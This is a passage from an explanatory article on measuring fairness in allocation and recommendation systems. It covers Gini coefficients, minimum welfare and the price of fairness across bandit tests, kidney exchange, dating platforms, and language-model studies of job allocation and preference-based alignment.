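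The loss can shrink slowly for other distributions. If values follow an exponential distribution, where a few are much larger than the rest, the same calculation only rules out losses above about 33% with 1,000 people and 22% with a million. The assumption that tastes are unrelated is also strong. Patients waiting for kidneys differ in how hard they are to match, so *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2014) examines the utility lost by being fair to hard-to-match patients.

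*Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) studies another kind of fairness, which requires people in different places to have the same chance of getting help when they need it. In one example, a committee has two generators to place in two villages before a storm. Village A has a 40% chance that two houses lose power, and village B has a 70% chance that three do. Placing both generators in B restores power to 1.4 houses on average. Placing one in each village restores power to 1.1, a loss of 21%, but gives houses that lose power in A a 50% chance of help instead of none.

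The loss in such problems depends on how demand varies. Donahue and Kleinberg proved that if the resource can be divided into fractions, equal chances cause no loss when demand in every place follows an exponential distribution or the related Weibull distribution. For power-law distributions, where extreme demand is more common, the loss stays below a fixed limit. If the units cannot be split, the loss can be almost total.

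*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) proves that when an algorithm selects people from two groups, fairness can reduce total utility by nearly 100% in the worst case, even if the groups are almost identical.

### Why a Gini coefficient gives no such limit

Bertsimas and colleagues' limits on the price of fairness apply to algorithms that maximise particular objectives. Such an algorithm never picks a policy if another would make some users better off and none worse off. The Gini coefficient doesn't show what an algorithm maximised. Policy C has a Gini of 0 and a price of fairness of 42.9%. If everyone rated the music at 0.4 instead of 4, the Gini would still be 0, but the price would be 94%.

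Bertsimas and colleagues (2012) give a small example in which choosing the policy with the lower Gini is a mistake, even without levelling down. One policy gives three parties 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.45, 0.55 and 0.72. The second has the lower Gini, 0.105 against 0.111, but also a lower total and a lower minimum. This is one reason they measured fairness by the minimum.

The price of fairness has a limit if the Gini is part of an objective that also counts the total, such as mean × (1 − *G*). The policy that maximises this score must score at least as high as the utilitarian policy, and if no utility is negative, its mean is at least as high as its score. Its price of fairness is therefore at most the Gini coefficient of the utilitarian policy. For the music policies, that limit is 22.9%, and the actual price of fairness for B is 8.6%. To find the limit, an evaluator has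 to run the utilitarian algorithm and compute its Gini.

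## What do tests of utilitarian against fairness-aware algorithms find?

Worst-case limits show how much total utility a fairness rule could lose, but not how much it usually loses or what the worst-off user gains. To measure these, researchers run utilitarian and fairness-aware algorithms on the same problems. Ahmed and Ghasemi's test is closest to the office-music example because the algorithm makes one choice at a time for everybody.

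### Ten users who want different things

In the main test, ten simulated users share ten options, and the algorithm starts with no information about their tastes. In each round it picks two options, and each user reports which of the two they prefer. The answers are partly random, so someone who usually prefers jazz to pop will sometimes answer pop.

The simulation picks one favourite option for each user at random, and the user prefers it to any other option with a probability between 0.6 and 1. As before, an option's utility depends on how it compares with the favourite, so the favourite has a utility of 1 and the others have utilities between 0 and 0.8, with an average of 0.4.

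All the algorithms begin with a tournament that eliminates options until only each user's favourite is left. After that they differ:

- Fair-ETC ("explore, then commit") plays each favourite against every other option a fixed number of times to estimate all the utilities. It then works out which lottery over the options has the highest Nash welfare and uses that lottery for the rest of the run.
- Fair-ε-Greedy recalculates the best lottery as it goes, and keeps testing options with a probability that shrinks over time.
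- Two utilitarian algorithms work in the same two ways but maximise the sum of utilities.
- Uniform-Over-Users picks one of the ten users at random in each round and plays that user's favourite.

The table gives averages over 30 runs, with 95% intervals. Each run's utility is the total over all its rounds. If each run lasted 200,000 rounds, as in the next test, Fair-ETC's mean is about 0.55 per round.

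| | Fair-ETC | Fair-ε-Greedy | Utilitarian | Uniform-Over-Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | 110,179 ± 2,579 | 109,633 ± 2,505 | 113,473 ± 2,311 | 100,076 ± 2,066 |
| Minimum welfare | 70,546 ± 3,615 | 71,798 ± 3,384 | 47,101 ± 5,886 | 73,568 ± 3,256 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.118 ± 0.010 | 0.116 ± 0.010 | 0.200 ± 0.015 | 0.088 ± 0.008 |
| Nash welfare (geometric mean) | 107,370 ± 2,379 | 106,950 ± 2,359 | 103,756 ± 3,002 | 98,668 ± 2,113 |
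| Regret | 202 ± 66 | 216 ± 72 | 405 ± 86 | 577 ± 228 |

Fair-ETC has 2.9% lower mean utility than the utilitarian column, 50% higher minimum welfare, and a Gini coefficient of 0.118 rather than 0.200. The intervals for mean utility overlap, so the size of that loss is uncertain, but the intervals for minimum welfare are far apart.

In each row of the utilitarian column, Ahmed and Ghasemi show the better result from the two utilitarian algorithms, so the mean may come from one and the Gini from the other. This favors the utilitarian side. Neither utilitarian algorithm had a minimum above 47,101 or a Gini below 0.200, so the fair algorithms lead both of them on those measures.

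### A baseline that wins on both fairness measures

Uniform-Over-Users has the highest minimum welfare, the lowest Gini coefficient and the lowest mean utility in the table. Ranking the algorithms by the two fairness measures alone would put it first. Compared with Fair-ETC, it gives the worst-off user about 4% more utility, a difference small enough to be noise, and lowers mean utility by 9%.

It does well because it spreads its choices over many options. Each user gets their favourite at least one round in ten and a mixture of other people's favourites the rest of the time. The tastes in this simulation are random, so a mixture of many options is worth about the same to everyone. Its total is low because it never looks for a compromise that many users would like nearly as much as their favourite.

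A policy could score well on fairness here without learning anything about the users. By a rough calculation, playing all ten options equally often would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.08, lower than any in the table. The worst-off user would do about as well as under Fair-ETC, but mean utility would fall to about 0.46 per round.

The two fair algorithms rank first on measures that also count the total. They have the highest Nash welfare, as expected, because they maximise it. They also have the highest mean × (1 − *G*), at about 97,000, compared with about 91,000 for the other two columns. The generalised Lorenz test doesn't rank Uniform-Over-Users against Fair-ETC, because Uniform-Over-Users' running totals start higher and end lower. No algorithm in the test tried to maximise minimum welfare, so the results don't show how high minimum welfare could go.

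### Majorities, minorities and sushi

In a second test, five or seven of the ten users shared a favourite and the rest had random tastes. The utilitarian algorithms favoured the majority more as it grew, which lowered minimum welfare and raised the Gini coefficient. The two fair algorithms kept the minimum high and the Gini low, and this time they beat Uniform-Over-Users on fairness. This is probably because Uniform-Over-Users picks a user at random, so with a majority of seven it plays their favourite at least seven times in ten, however little the other three like it.

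The third test used real preferences from a 2003 dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. Ahmed and Ghasemi grouped people with similar rankings into five or ten clusters and treated each cluster as one user. The probability that a user prefers tuna to squid is the share of people in the cluster who ranked tuna higher. They moved any probability between 0.4 and 0.6 to the nearer end of that range, so that every cluster had a clear favourite.

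With five clusters, the fair algorithms had the lowest Gini coefficients and the highest minimum utility. With ten, Uniform-Over-Users did slightly better on both measures but had much lower Nash welfare. Averaging within clusters hides differences between the people in them, and each cluster counts equally regardless of size.

### What it costs to learn

Regret, in the last row of the table, is the gap between the highest possible Nash welfare and the Nash welfare of the algorithm's policy, summed over all rounds. It includes losses while the algorithm is learning and losses from settling on an imperfect policy. Nash welfare here is the product of ten utilities below 1, so it is small, about 0.0025 if all ten utilities are 0.55.

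Ahmed and Ghasemi proved that no algorithm can keep regret low on every problem. To learn how much a user likes an option, the algorithm has to play it against that user's favourite. If the favourite gives everyone else zero utility, playing it makes the product of the users' utilities zero.

Suppose several options suit everyone about equally well, except that one user likes one of them slightly more, by an amount ε. About *M* options need checking, where *M* is the smaller of the number of users and the number of options. Telling options apart takes about 1/ε² comparisons each, so finding the best one takes about *M*/ε² rounds, each with a substantial loss. Settling for another option loses about ε per round, or ε*T* over *T* rounds. The two total losses are equal when ε is (*M*/*T*)^(1/3), and each is then about *M*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3).

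For any algorithm, there is therefore a problem on which regret grows at least in proportion to *T*^(2/3). At that rate, a run 1,000 times as long has about 100 times the regret, so the average loss per round drops to a tenth. With a single user, the regret of the best algorithms for this kind of feedback grows only with the logarithm of *T*. The two fair algorithms match the *T*^(2/3) growth apart from logarithmic factors.

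This limit mainly reflects how hard it is to learn what many different people want when they only ever compare two options. Ahmed and Ghasemi describe it as the cost of fairness, but that seems too strong. A utilitarian algorithm would seem to face the same difficulty, because one user's favourite also lowers the sum of utilities if it is worthless to everyone else.

### Who had a say

Uniform-Over-Users can also be defended regardless of its results, because it gives every user the same influence over what the algorithm does. Caiata and colleagues call this procedural fairness. They cite the psychologists Lind and Tyler, who describe a woman who went to court over a traffic ticket. The judge dismissed the case, but she left angry because nobody had heard her evidence.

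Their definition gives each user an equal share of a policy's probability and requires that share to go only to the user's favourite options. When everyone has a single favourite, this is the same rule as Uniform-Over-Users. If two of three users like only the first of two options and the third likes only the second, a procedurally fair policy plays the first option two-thirds of the time. A utilitarian policy always plays the first option, and a policy that minimises inequality plays each option half the time.

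A policy's score for giving everyone a say is the most probability that can be assigned to users' favourites without giving anyone more than an equal share. The half-and-half policy scores 5/6 because the two users who like the first option are together owed two-thirds of the probability, but the policy gives that option only half.

Caiata and colleagues compared six objectives on 7,776 simulated cases with two to ten users and two to ten options. They assumed the algorithm already knew every user's utilities, so the test compares the objectives, not how well an algorithm learns. A policy's total score is its total utility divided by the greatest possible total. Its equality score is based on the average squared gap in utility between pairs of users, and is 1 when that average is as small as possible.

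| Policy maximises | Say | Equality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Equality | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Sum of utilities | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Minimum welfare | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Nash welfare | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Generalised Gini welfare | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

They conclude that equal say gives the best balance of the three scores, since it loses little on the other two while every other objective loses a lot on say. That conclusion depends on counting say, because Nash welfare does as well as equal say on equality and better on the total.

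The equality score also differs little between the policies. Even the utilitarian policy scores 0.97, because squaring a gap of less than 1 makes it smaller. If perfect equality were possible, a score of 0.97 would still allow typical gaps of about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. A Gini coefficient would probably have differed more between the policies.

The scores were further apart in an example built from real preferences. Caiata and colleagues sampled 50 people who had ranked four options in an online experiment, and assigned utilities of 0.9, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.1 to their first to fourth choices. The equal-say policy reached 0.90 of the greatest total utility, with an equality score of 0.99. The utilitarian policy scored only 0.38 on say and 0.86 on equality. Maximising the utility of the worst-off person gave perfect equality but 0.80 of the greatest total.

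Equal say loses the most utility when a good compromise is available. In one of their examples, the first user gets 1 from one option and 0.99 from another, and the second user gets 0 and 1. Maximising Nash welfare means always playing the second option, which gives utilities of 0.99 and 1, but the first user never gets their favourite. Equal say plays each option half the time, which raises the first user's utility to 0.995 but cuts the second's to 0.5. Minimum welfare falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the Gini rises from 0.003 to 0.166, and the total falls by about a quarter.

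Caiata and colleagues accept losses like this because, in their view, a good second choice can make up for lost utility but not for lost influence. That view is more convincing for a vote on public spending, where people may care about having been heard, than for a playlist, where the first user would hardly notice the difference. Still, an evaluator who cares about influence has to measure it separately from the Gini coefficient and minimum welfare.

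### Dating platforms

On a dating platform, people on each side see a ranked list of people on the other side, and two people match only if both express interest. Tomita and Yokoyama (2025), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, define a user's utility as their expected number of matches. This number depends on how much the user and the people on the other side like each other, and on how high they appear in each other's lists.

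The utilitarian method chooses everyone's lists to maximise the number of matches. The fair method chooses the lists shown to one side to maximise the Nash welfare of the other, then swaps sides, and repeats until the lists stop changing. Besides the Gini coefficient, the tests count cases of envy, where a user would expect more matches with somebody else's places in the lists than with their own. Showing everyone in every position equally often would eliminate envy but could produce far fewer matches.

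The simulations had 75 users on one side and 50 on the other. They varied how much users agreed about who was attractive, on a scale from 0, where tastes were entirely individual, to 1, where everyone would have ranked people in the same order. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Agreement about who is attractive | Matches, utilitarian | Matches, Nash welfare | Loss | Envy, utilitarian | Envy, Nash welfare |
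|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136.4 | 136.0 | 0.3% | 21 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 107.9 | 105.6 | 2.1% | 84 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 97.6 | 92.1 | 5.6% | 738 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 90.5 | 79.6 | 12.0% | 2,465 | 2.1 |

Fairness reduces total utility very little when users' tastes differ, because almost everyone can have a prominent place in the lists of people who like them. It reduces total utility more when tastes are similar, because users compete for the same few people, and moving someone up a list means moving a more popular person down. Nguyen and colleagues found much the same with services for homeless households.

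The loss was larger with real users. Tomita and Yokoyama took 200 men and 200 women from a Japanese dating platform and estimated their preferences from the likes they had sent and answered. The utilitarian method gave 111.4 expected matches, with Gini coefficients of 0.52 and 0.60 for the two sides. Maximising Nash welfare lowered the coefficients to 0.38 and 0.48 but also cut expected matches by 19%, to 90.4. Even the fairer result is very unequal, because no order of recommendations can make everybody equally popular.

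Another test used records from speed-dating events held between 2002 and 2004, with about 275 people on each side. The exact method was too slow for so many people, so the test used a faster approximation. The utilitarian method produced 160.0 matches and Nash welfare produced 132.0, or 17.5% fewer, while the Gini coefficients fell from 0.52 to 0.40 and from 0.53 to 0.42.

A simpler method, which repeatedly finds the best overall pairing of people and fills the lists one position at a time, did better than the utilitarian one on that data. It produced 180.5 matches with Gini coefficients of 0.47 and 0.48, so it had more matches and less inequality than the method meant to maximise matches. Nash welfare loses 27% of matches compared with the simpler method, rather than the 17.5% measured against the utilitarian one. The measured loss from fairness is too low whenever the utilitarian algorithm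 fails to reach the true maximum.

Tomita and Yokoyama also tested objectives between the utilitarian one and Nash welfare. One of them raises each user's expected matches to the power 0.6 before adding them, which is α-fairness with α = 0.4. With the fast approximation on the Japanese data, it produced 1.4% fewer matches than the utilitarian method and lowered both Gini coefficients by about 0.09. Maximising Nash welfare lowered them by about 0.15 but produced 18% fewer matches. A platform that wanted some fairness without losing many matches would have good reason to consider these intermediate objectives.

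### Kidney exchange

Unlike the other tests, most of the kidney computations by Chang and colleagues allow no loss of total utility. In many pools, several plans achieve the maximum number of transplants. An ordinary programme takes whichever of these its software finds first, so the choice depends on software details that nobody chose for medical reasons.

The experiment used 25 test pools built from the records of a US kidney exchange programme, the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation. Each pool had 200 patient–donor pairs and 10 altruistic donors, who offer a kidney without having a patient of their own and so can start a chain of transplants. The experiment compared three ways of choosing among the largest plans: taking the software's own answer, shuffling the order of the problem's variables and constraints before running the software, and drawing from the leximin lottery.

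Leximin gave about a one-in-five chance of a transplant to pairs that the software's own answer would almost never include. Calculating the lottery took about ten seconds on a laptop. Shuffling came close to leximin and is much easier to add to an existing programme, although it gave the pairs with the lowest chances a smaller chance than leximin did.

Some pairs are not in any of the largest plans, so a lottery among those plans can't help them. But Chang and colleagues proved that if a programme allows two-way and three-way swaps, any pair that could take part in a swap can be included in a plan that serves at most three fewer pairs than the maximum.

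In the proof's worst case, the excluded pair needs two partners for a three-way swap, and each is already in a separate three-way swap with two other pairs. Breaking up those swaps gives the excluded pair a transplant but leaves four others without one, a net loss of three. The earlier example with seven pairs reaches this limit. If the longest swap has *L* pairs, the limit is (*L* − 1)² − 1, which is zero for two-way swaps and eight for four-way swaps.

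This limit, unlike the general limits on the price of fairness, does not grow with the number of patients. Three transplants are half the total in the seven-pair example, but only 6% in the 200-pair pools, where plans with two-way and three-way swaps served 47.5 pairs on average. In about half of the pools, plans that served at most one pair fewer than the maximum were enough to give every such pair a chance. Allowing three-way swaps made a bigger difference to the number of pairs served, because plans limited to two-way swaps served only 35.1 pairs on average.

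This limit applies only to giving each pair some chance. Maximising the lowest chance may mean using the smaller plans often, and the lottery then loses more on average than one that uses them rarely. If it draws only on plans within the limit, it never loses more than three.

Chang and colleagues also simulated a programme over 25 months, with one of the pools arriving every 30 days and unmatched pairs staying on. The software gave extra weight to pairs that had waited longer, as real programmes do. The table shows waiting times in 30-day months, averaged over 30 random orders of arrival.

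| | Pairs matched | Mean wait | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way swaps, software's own answer | 1,243.5 | 3.71 | 11.10 |
| Two-way swaps, shuffled | 1,243.5 | 3.53 | 10.43 |
| Two-way swaps, leximin | 1,243.4 | 3.52 | 10.43 |
| Two- and three-way swaps, software's own answer | 1,531.3 | 2.94 | 8.03 |
| Two- and three-way swaps, shuffled | 1,531.4 | 2.80 | 7.45 |
| Two- and three-way swaps, leximin | 1,531.5 | 2.80 | 7.46 |

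With two-way swaps, leximin shortened the mean wait by about six days and the 90th percentile by about 20 days, and it matched practically the same number of pairs. Shuffling did just as well, perhaps partly because it gives a new chance each time to pairs that the software could otherwise pass over every month.

The average wait includes only pairs that got a transplant, so it leaves out the worst-off patients, who never got one. About 5,000 pairs arrived during the simulation, so roughly three-quarters of them went without a transplant when the programme allowed only two-way swaps. A shorter wait benefits the matched pairs, but it does not show that the programme treated the others more fairly.

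### Why the cost varies so much between studies

Similar rules can lose very different amounts of mean utility in different studies. Playing a random user's favourite lost 12% in Ahmed and Ghasemi's test, but equal say, which is nearly the same rule, lost only 3% on average in the simulations by Caiata and colleagues. Their simulated users often had several favourites, and some sets of users had almost identical tastes, so pleasing one user tended to please others. In the dating simulations, the loss from maximising Nash welfare ranged from 0.3% to 12%, depending only on how far tastes agreed.

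In most of these tests, researchers chose the users' tastes. When they used real data, they still had to turn rankings, likes or medical records into utilities. The main bandit test had ten users, and the simulations by Caiata and colleagues had at most ten. The dating and kidney tests had a few hundred people at a time, far fewer than a large online service has. None of the studies asked the people affected whether they found the results fair.

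Most of the fairness-aware algorithms also maximised something other than the two measures. Ahmed and Ghasemi's and Tomita and Yokoyama's maximised Nash welfare. The exception was the kidney lottery, which used leximin and so did maximise minimum welfare. The lower Gini coefficients were therefore a side effect. This makes them better evidence than if the algorithms had minimised the Gini directly, which an algorithm can do by levelling down. But it also means the tests don't show how low the coefficient could go at the same total utility.

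## What have the measures shown about language models?

Researchers have applied these measures to language models that hand out something scarce, as a kidney programme does, and to models that serve people who want different things, as the office music system does.

### A model that hands out work

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a language model acts as the mayor of a small town and assigns jobs to 12 residents. The residents are smaller language models, and the jobs are maths problems and questions that require combining several facts. The jobs come in 63 sequences of 50, grouped so that the same residents tend to do well throughout a sequence. If a resident fails, the mayor can give the job to someone else. Residents earn a commission for every job they receive, whether or not they succeed.

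Fairness is one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of jobs each resident receives. Efficiency, or return on cost, is the number of correct answers divided by a computing cost that rises with answer length and is higher for slower models. The overall score is fairness times efficiency. Shi and colleagues tested 20 models and four simple rules.

| Allocator | Fairness (1 − Gini) | Return on cost | Score |
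|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025), ranked 1st | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ranked 5th | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Grok 4, ranked 16th | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning), ranked 20th | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest jobs | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: those with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| Rule: a random resident | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
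| Rule: one of the six with the best returns | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

Assigning jobs at random would have ranked sixth among the 20 models. The rule built for fairness and the rule built for efficiency both beat every model.

If *k* of the 12 residents share the jobs equally and the rest get none, fairness is *k*/12. DeepSeek-V3 therefore divided the jobs about as unequally as if seven residents had shared them all equally, and GPT-5 as if five had. The limits derived earlier imply that the resident with the fewest jobs got at most 56% of an average share under DeepSeek-V3 and at most 36% under GPT-5, and could have got none under either model.

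Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency, sacrificing equality for productivity. The models did share jobs less equally than chance would, but they gained little productivity by doing so. The highest return any of them achieved was 69.46, compared with 122.19 for the efficiency rule. Using the efficiency rule on 18% of the sequences and the fairness rule on the rest would match DeepSeek-V3's average return, with fairness of 0.83 instead of 0.59. For every other model, too, a mixture of the two rules gives the same return with more fairness, so the models seem to have been poor allocators more than utilitarian ones.

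One reason may be that the mayor starts with a table of each resident's scores on public tests. When Grok 4 was mayor, the number of jobs a resident received correlated at 0.88 with those scores and only 0.26 with the returns the resident actually produced. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. This doesn't explain everything, because the jobs GPT-5 assigned followed actual returns nearly as closely as DeepSeek-V3's did, with a correlation of 0.74.

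### What the product rewards

The score resembles the mean × (1 − *G*) formula in *The AI Economist*, which calculates both the mean and the Gini coefficient from the same incomes. The score here instead combines the Gini of jobs received with the return, measured in correct answers per unit of cost, so it does not measure the residents' welfare. If half of all attempts failed and every resident therefore received twice as many jobs, everyone would earn twice the commission and the Gini would not change, but the return and the score would halve.

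Multiplying fairness by return also means that only proportional changes matter. An allocator can halve its fairness without lowering its score if it doubles its return, which is how a rule that gave most residents almost nothing came second. Shi and colleagues chose the product so that neither goal could be sacrificed completely, but a large enough gain in one still makes up for a severe loss in the other.

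The published scores also depend on whether the averaging is done before or after the multiplication. Multiplying Claude Sonnet 4's two averages gives 33.8, which would put it first among the models. Its published score of 27.98 is presumably the average of 63 separate products, which would be lower if the model's returns tended to be higher in the sequences where it shared jobs less equally.

In the benchmark's story, each job brings a commission, so the number of jobs a resident gets is a reasonable stand-in for utility. This assumes that every job is worth the same to every resident. If the jobs were chores, the worst-off resident would be the one with the most jobs, but the Gini coefficient would be the same. Since the residents are programs, the count can't be checked against anyone's satisfaction.

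The results also depend heavily on the instructions. The prompt asks the mayor to be fair and efficient without mentioning the product or saying how to balance the two. When Shi and colleagues added a threat of penalties for inequality, fairness rose by 0.08 on average across ten models and the return fell by 6.26. Promising rewards for equal shares had a similar effect. A model's leaderboard position therefore partly reflects how it interprets a vague request.

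The models date from March to September 2025. The published version, *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), still covers 20 models, and nobody appears to have rerun the benchmark on newer ones.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested models against several ideas of fairness, including maximin, and found that the models' answers were a poor match for people's preferences about how to share resources. Comparing models with people is a useful complement to the benchmark because it doesn't need a formula to decide how much equality is right.

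### How pooled feedback can favour a majority

Developers train most assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators pick the better of two responses. Developers then fit a reward model that predicts these choices and train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The usual version pools everyone's choices without recording who made them.

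Suppose 80 users mildly prefer short answers and 20 strongly prefer detailed ones. A short answer has a utility of 1 for each majority user, a detailed answer has a utility of 6 for each minority user, and the kind of answer a user likes less has a utility of 0. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of such choices, the probability of picking an answer depends on the difference in utility between the two. Majority users then pick the short answer 73% of the time and minority users almost never do, so short answers win 59% of all comparisons.

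| Policy | Share of short answers | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the kind that wins most comparisons | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Follow a randomly chosen user each time | 59% | 0.59 | 2.49 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Maximise the mean | 0% | 0 | 6 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Maximise the worse-off group's utility | 86% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |

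An assistant trained hard on the pooled reward ends up near the first row, where the minority always gets the answer it dislikes. This isn't even the utilitarian choice, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers and only indirectly how much. Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that pooled choices need not reveal average utilities. They study an alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats in pooled comparisons. Its guarantee covers average welfare but does not extend to groups of users.

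Maximising the mean doesn't always protect minorities either. Here it favours the minority because the minority's preference is six times as strong as the majority's. If it were less than four times as strong, the utilitarian assistant would also give everyone short answers.

Such a model estimates utilities from how consistently people choose, so an annotator who chooses carelessly looks like one with weak preferences. This makes comparisons between users' utilities unreliable, and every row of the table after the second depends on those comparisons.

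### MaxMin-RLHF

In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which applies the maximin rule to this problem. It treats users as belonging to a few types with different preferences and trains the assistant to maximise the reward of the worst-off type, shown in the last row of the example's table.

The method has the properties of maximin described earlier, so it gives no weight to gains by anyone outside the worst-off group. It also protects types of user, so a person whose tastes fit none of the types can still do badly. The utilities in the last row are equal because of the scale. The minority's preference is so strong that one detailed answer in seven gives it as much utility as the majority, and a minority user might not regard that as equal treatment.

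### Accuracy across users

Another approach is to give the reward model information about each user, such as their past choices. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, show that this is not enough, because users with common preferences still dominate the training data. Their method aims for a Pareto improvement between groups, raising accuracy for users with rare preferences without lowering it for the rest. It has three steps:

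1. Train a reward model on everybody's data. It mostly learns what the majority likes.
2. Make copies and train each one further on the data of one minority group.
3. Train a single model to reproduce, for each user, the judgements of the copy that specialises in that user's group.

The final model needs the group labels only during training, which matters because a deployed system usually doesn't know a new user's group.

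Utility here is accuracy, meaning how often the reward model correctly predicts which of two responses a user prefers. Zhao and colleagues tested seven methods on two sets of simulated users. Personal-LLM has 100 users, and the 15 with the least common preferences form the minority. DSP has 500 users divided among five preferred answer styles, three of which have only 5% of users each. The table compares PAFO with the ordinary pooled model and with reweighting, which counts minority examples more heavily in training.

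| Test and method | Overall accuracy | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Gini across users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM, pooled | 83.20% | 56.67% | 87.88% | 0.102 |
| Personal-LLM, reweighted | 87.60% | 73.33% | 90.12% | 0.074 |
| Personal-LLM, PAFO | 88.65% | 75.00% | 91.06% | 0.070 |
| DSP, pooled | 71.67% | 31.47% | 78.76% | 0.142 |
| DSP, reweighted | 75.83% | 72.73% | 76.38% | 0.076 |
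| DSP, PAFO | 78.08% | 74.47% | 78.72% | 0.073 |

On DSP, the pooled model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss because it had learned the majority's preferences and applied them to people who wanted something else. PAFO more than doubled accuracy for the minority and left it almost unchanged for the majority, which is strong evidence that the original gap was not an unavoidable trade-off.

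The evidence that PAFO beats simpler remedies is weaker. Each Personal-LLM user had 20 test questions, so the minority's accuracy is measured on 300 answers, and PAFO got five more of them right than reweighting did. Chance also inflates the Gini coefficients substantially. If all 100 users had a true accuracy of 88.65%, 20 questions each would still produce a measured Gini of about 0.045, so well over half of PAFO's 0.070 could be noise. On DSP, if users also had 20 test questions each, chance alone would produce a Gini of about 0.067, so a fairer method could have improved very little on PAFO's 0.073.

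Measuring accuracy from 0% is also debatable. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, so a reward model that does no better provides no information about the user. If we count only accuracy above 50%, PAFO's Gini coefficient on Personal-LLM rises from 0.070 to 0.16 and the pooled model's from 0.10 to 0.26.

The Gini coefficient and minority accuracy ranked the seven methods in the same order on Personal-LLM. On DSP they ranked one pair differently. A method that penalises differences between users had a better Gini coefficient than a personalised model without any fairness measure (0.080 against 0.082) but lower minority accuracy (69.13% against 69.67%). Such close agreement is unsurprising when most of the inequality comes from one badly served group. The Gini coefficient does not identify that group, so Zhao and colleagues also report how steeply accuracy rises with the popularity of a user's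 preferences. PAFO reduced that slope from 0.77 to 0.42 on Personal-LLM.

Their "Min Acc." column reports minority accuracy, though the label is easy to misread as minimum accuracy. The figure is an average over the whole minority, so accuracy for the worst-served user may be far lower. Because it is also judged on averages, a Pareto improvement between groups can leave some users worse off.

Accurate predictions are also only a step towards good answers. Zhao and colleagues did not ask people to check their results. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a study of whose preferences developers should collect, used human raters, but they judged whether responses suited a written profile. The paper recommends instead asking the people whose preferences the system is supposed to represent.

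### The worst-off of 2,387 annotators

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, come closer to measuring what real people would get. They used 2,387 annotators' comparisons of model responses to estimate each person's preferences separately, then calculated how well each person would do under several ways of combining those preferences. A person's welfare is zero if the system picks between the two responses at random and negative if it does worse for them than random choice. They trained no model, so the results describe ideal versions of each method.

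They prove that, under their assumptions, pooled RLHF gives everyone the same expected welfare as picking a random annotator for each question and copying that person's choice, as in the second row of the earlier table. The utilitarian policy, pooled RLHF and a policy that follows a random annotator's ideal all left some people with negative welfare. The random-annotator policy is close to Uniform-Over-Users, the rule that plays a random user's favourite. Its total welfare was 26% below the maximum, but it had the smallest differences in welfare between people.

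They propose a welfare floor as a remedy. They show that maximising the mean subject to a floor works like maximising a weighted sum that gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. A designer can set the floor at the highest minimum that any policy achieves, then choose the policy with the highest mean among those that reach it. This avoids the waste that maximin allowed in the clinic example.

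Raising the floor towards zero removed the harm but lowered the mean. Most of that drop came from a few annotators whose protection constrained the policy for everyone else. The method may have estimated some of these annotators' preferences badly. It had about 57 comparisons per person and predicted held-out choices correctly 74.5% of the time, and a different form of utility function gave individual welfare figures that correlated with the originals at only 0.79. The lowest of 2,387 noisy estimates is likely to be too low, so a floor can lower the mean to protect someone who may not need it.

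Wojtowicz and colleagues compare variances rather than Gini coefficients, which would be a poor choice here because some welfare figures are negative. They plot the welfare of the worst-off annotator alongside the mean and the best-off. Such figures for an individual seem to be rare. Zhao and colleagues, for example, report a Gini coefficient across users but not the lowest accuracy for any one user.

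### Assistants that answer to several people

A workplace assistant may receive conflicting requests from several people at once. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in this situation in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. They describe the assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum of users' utilities within limits on what it may do, but their tests check whether it follows fixed rules. They report neither a Gini coefficient nor the utility of the worst-off user.

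Equality is the wrong goal for some of the tests. When a chief executive and an engineer give conflicting instructions, the correct answer is to follow the chief executive, so an assistant that treated them equally would fail. Yang and colleagues stress that this hierarchy is part of the test, not a recommendation.

Scheduling a meeting comes closest to measuring minimum welfare. The assistant collects people's availability over several messages and must find a time that suits every required attendee. If a suitable time is worth 1 to an attendee and an unsuitable one 0, the assistant succeeds only when the lowest utility is 1. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 69.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 68.5%. Success fell as groups grew, as we would expect when one unsuited attendee brings the minimum to zero. With five attendees, an assistant with an independent 96%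 chance of satisfying each one would satisfy all five only 82% of the time.

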